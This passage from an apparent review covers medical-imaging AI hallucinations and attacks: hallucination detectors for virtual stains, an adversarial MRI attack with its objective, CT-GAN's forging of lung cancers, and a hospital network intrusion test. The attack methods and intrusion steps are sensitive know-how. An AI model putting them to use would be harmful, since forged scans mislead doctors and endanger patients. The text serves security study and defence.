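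Pathologists face the same difficulty with virtual stains. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A robust and scalable framework for hallucination detection in virtual tissue staining*, warn that a model could add tumour cells to benign tissue, or add dividing cells that make a tumour seem more aggressive. Their detector, AQuA, needs no real stain for comparison. It converts the virtual stain back into an image of unstained tissue, virtually stains that image again, and repeats the cycle several times. A classifier then checks the resulting sequence of images for signs of error.

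AQuA classified 99.8% of about 2,100 kidney images and 97.8% of about 2,400 lung images correctly. In a comparison with three pathologists, it rejected all 61 kidney images from poorly trained models, while the pathologists accepted some that contained realistic hallucinations. However, the "bad" images in these tests came from models whose training had stopped too early. AQuA may partly have learned to recognise such models, so its accuracy could be lower for a single false cell in an otherwise good image. It did detect the failures of an overfitted model it hadn't encountered in training.

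Detection works less well on other models' errors. *HalluGen* (2025) trained a detector on artificial hallucinations, giving it both the restored image and the original measurement. Its AUC, a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection, was 0.91 for hallucinations that contradict the measurement and 0.77 for those consistent with it. On real outputs from restoration models, the AUC was 0.73. *Hallucination Detection in Virtually-Stained Histology* (2024) likewise describes false stains as hard to detect when they fall within the normal range of real ones.

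A hospital can also look for warning signs before or during translation. *Scalable, trustworthy generative model for virtual multi-staining from H&E whole slide images* (2025) uses a discriminator to exclude damaged or unusual tissue images before virtual staining, but this doesn't catch errors the model makes on good inputs. Quintero, Cerviño and colleagues, in *Evaluation of model uncertainty in AI-based synthetic CT generation from CBCT*, point out that synthetic CTs normally don't show where the model was uncertain, so staff may overlook poorly predicted regions that lead to a wrong dose. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) presents algorithms that assess whether a reconstruction method can be trusted, and tests them on accelerated MRI.

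### Adding a line to an MRI scan

An attacker can deliberately cause hallucinations. Buğday and colleagues attacked two networks that reconstruct MRI scans: a U-Net and E2E-VarNet, which refines the image in several steps while keeping it close to the measurements. Neither network trains against a discriminator, so they aren't GANs, and the results don't show how a GAN would respond.

The attack perturbs the scanner's raw data, z, which record the strength of coarse and fine waves in the picture instead of its pixels. It looks for a perturbation δ that minimises

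‖m · (F(z + δ) − t)‖² / |m| + ‖(1 − m) · (F(z + δ) − F(z))‖² / |1 − m|

F is the network, and t is the normal reconstruction with a short white line drawn in the middle. The mask m is 1 where the line goes and 0 elsewhere, and |m| is the number of pixels it covers. The first term makes the line appear, and the second keeps the rest of the picture unchanged. The search works much like I-FGSM with a random start, takes 150 steps, and needs full access to the network.

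The data were knee and brain scans from fastMRI, a public collection. The attack could change each raw value by at most 0.000001. This limit is hard to interpret without the scale of the raw data, so the table shows the average error relative to the strength of the picture. "Input" error is the difference between simple pictures made from the raw data before and after the attack, and "output" error is the difference between the networks' reconstructions. "Multi-coil" scans combine signals from several receivers.

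| Network and scans | Input error | Output error | Output SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, single-coil knee | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.95 |
| U-Net, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| U-Net, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.68 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil knee | 0.02 | 0.42 | 0.93 |
| E2E-VarNet, multi-coil brain | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.98 |

A change of 1% or 2% in the input changed the output by 10% to 76% on average. The damage often spread well beyond the line. Some brain scans gained what looked like extra sulci, the grooves on the brain's surface, and the joint changed shape in some knee scans.

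It is less clear how often the line appeared as planned. Buğday and colleagues treat the tiny final loss, usually 10⁻⁸ or less, as a sign of success. But the loss was also tiny for the U-Net's brain scans, which changed by 76%, so the pixel values must be very small. The paper reports no success rate based on whether the line is visible and no radiologists' readings, and the researchers judged the example pictures themselves.

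Ordinary quality scores showed a difference when the normal reconstruction was available for comparison, but a hospital wouldn't have it if someone had tampered with its data. The researchers therefore used three standard scores, including SSIM, to compare each network's output with a reconstruction by total variation, an older method without a neural network. The scores for attacked and normal scans overlapped almost completely. Any two methods produce somewhat different pictures, and a score averaged over the whole picture can't distinguish these harmless differences from a small false feature.

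The paper's experiment doesn't establish its further conclusion that ordinary noise could easily cause such hallucinations. The attack computes the most harmful perturbation, and against face editors, random noise was much less effective than computed perturbations. Earlier studies disagree about whether neural networks are less stable than older reconstruction methods.

Comparable attacks on GANs that produce synthetic CT or virtual stains appear scarce. Since pix2pix and CycleGAN are vulnerable when they process other kinds of images, medical versions probably are too, but how much a perturbation could change a dose or a diagnosis is largely untested. The detectors described above dealt with accidental errors. Buğday and colleagues expect that attackers could adapt to any trained detector, and call for methods with mathematical guarantees.

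### CT-GAN: forging lung cancer

An attacker who can alter the finished scan doesn't need to fool a network. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) used GANs to add lung cancers to CT scans and to remove real ones. Possible motives include murder, insurance fraud, and forcing a politician to step down.

CT-GAN adapts pix2pix to three dimensions. It cuts a cube of 32 points per side from the scan, erases a 16-point cube in the middle, and has a generator fill the gap to fit the surrounding tissue. It then adds noise to match the scan's texture and pastes the cube back. One of its two generators was trained on cancerous growths 10 to 16 mm across, and the other on harmless spots under 3 mm. The researchers also tried CycleGAN, but it couldn't add realistic cancers.

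Mirsky and colleagues had only 169 growths to train the first generator, so they flipped, shifted and rotated them to make 11,323 training examples. Each GAN took 26 hours to train on one graphics card.

Three radiologists with two to seven years of experience first read 80 scans without knowing about the attack, which had added cancer to 30 of the scans and removed it from another 30. After being warned, they read 20 more, including five with cancer added and five with cancer removed. The table shows how often they gave the diagnosis the attacker wanted.

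| Altered scans | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer added, diagnosed as cancer | 99% | 60% |
| Cancer removed, diagnosed as healthy | 94% | 87% |

On unaltered scans in the first test, the radiologists missed a real cancer in only one of 30 readings and never reported cancer in a healthy patient. They said a third of the added cancers needed immediate surgery or a biopsy.

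(The paper also gives averages of 99.2% and 95.8% before the warning, and 70% and 90% after it. These match the table if they include an AI screening program as a fourth reader that was wrong every time. The patient-by-patient results give a slightly lower figure for removed cancers before the warning: 81 of 90 readings, or 90%.)

The warning helped the radiologists recognize added cancers but made little difference for removed ones, perhaps because a removal leaves nothing suspicious to examine. It also led them to doubt real findings, and they had little confidence in their answers. The exact percentages are uncertain because there were only 15 readings of each kind after the warning.

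Pasting in a real cancer from another patient worked much worse. One of the radiologists, who knew to look for forgeries, identified all ten pasted cancers but also called three of ten genuine ones fake. The GAN's ability to blend a growth into its surroundings therefore seems important.

### How hard is it to reach the scans?

Mirsky and colleagues tested this at one hospital, with its permission. They waited at night until cleaning staff opened the doors, then took 30 seconds to connect a small computer between the CT scanner's workstation and the hospital's image network. They could control the device from a waiting room about 20 metres away, and they intercepted a scan of a medical dummy. The hospital's network sent the scan unencrypted. Within ten minutes, they had also collected passwords for more than 27 staff members.

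An internet search also found 1,849 medical image servers and 842 hospital image archive servers exposed online. The supplier of the hospital's archive software, which had more than 2,000 installations, said encrypting this traffic was not common practice. The attack was therefore realistic in 2019 for a determined intruder or a dishonest employee. The evidence comes from one break-in and a search for exposed servers, so it doesn't show how many hospitals would be equally easy to attack today.

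The MRI attack would probably be harder to carry out. The intruder would have to change the raw data before reconstruction, which usually happens on or near the scanner, and would need a copy of the network. Someone with that much access might find it easier to alter the finished image with a tool like CT-GAN.

### Protecting scans with MITS-GAN

The idea behind protected photographs also applies to scans. Pasqualino, Guarnera and colleagues (2024), in *MITS-GAN*, trained a generator, G, to add a faint perturbation to each slice of a CT scan so that CT-GAN damages the picture when it tries to alter it. A discriminator keeps the protected slice similar to the original, x. A second loss measures how much CT-GAN, written M, changes the protected slice:

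L = E[(M(G(x, δ)) − G(x, δ))²]

Here δ is random noise, which G turns into a perturbation. Training raises L so that tampering leaves obvious flaws. (In the paper's combined formula, the generator lowers this loss, but according to the text, training maximises it.) CT-GAN erases the centre of the region before filling it, so only the perturbation in the surrounding tissue can affect the result.

The researchers used 888 lung scans, 80% of them for training, and compared MITS-GAN with TAFIM, an earlier protection for face photographs. The table compares each version with the original scan, within the 32-by-32-pixel square that CT-GAN alters.

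| Measure | MITS-GAN | TAFIM |
|---|---|---|
| SSIM, protected only | 0.992 | 0.972 |
| SSIM, protected and altered | 0.740 | 0.866 |
| Perceptual distance, protected only | 0.372 | 0.342 |
| Perceptual distance, protected and altered | 0.591 | 0.346 |

Tampered scans differed more from the originals under MITS-GAN's protection than under TAFIM's, as intended. But the results don't show how much of this difference comes from the protection. A successful forgery also differs from the original, because it contains a new tumour, and the paper gives no scores for tampering with an unprotected scan. More than half of MITS-GAN's final perceptual distance was already present before any tampering, so the protection may harm the image more than the paper suggests.

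Pasqualino and colleagues report no radiologists' readings, so it is unknown whether doctors would notice the flaws or whether the perturbation would affect a genuine diagnosis. They also tested only one fixed copy of CT-GAN, but an attacker could train a different model, retrain CT-GAN on protected scans, or try to remove the perturbation first. The paper suggests adding the protection later, in the background, but a device like the one in the hospital test would alter the scan before then, on its way to the archive.

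A digital signature is a more dependable defence against this kind of forgery. The scanner signs each file, and the viewing program warns the radiologist if anything has changed since. This works whichever model the forger uses, and it doesn't alter the image. The standard file format for medical scans already supports signatures, but Mirsky and colleagues had not seen a hospital archive use them. A signature doesn't help if the attacker controls the scanner or if the hospital's own GAN adds a false tumour before the file is signed.
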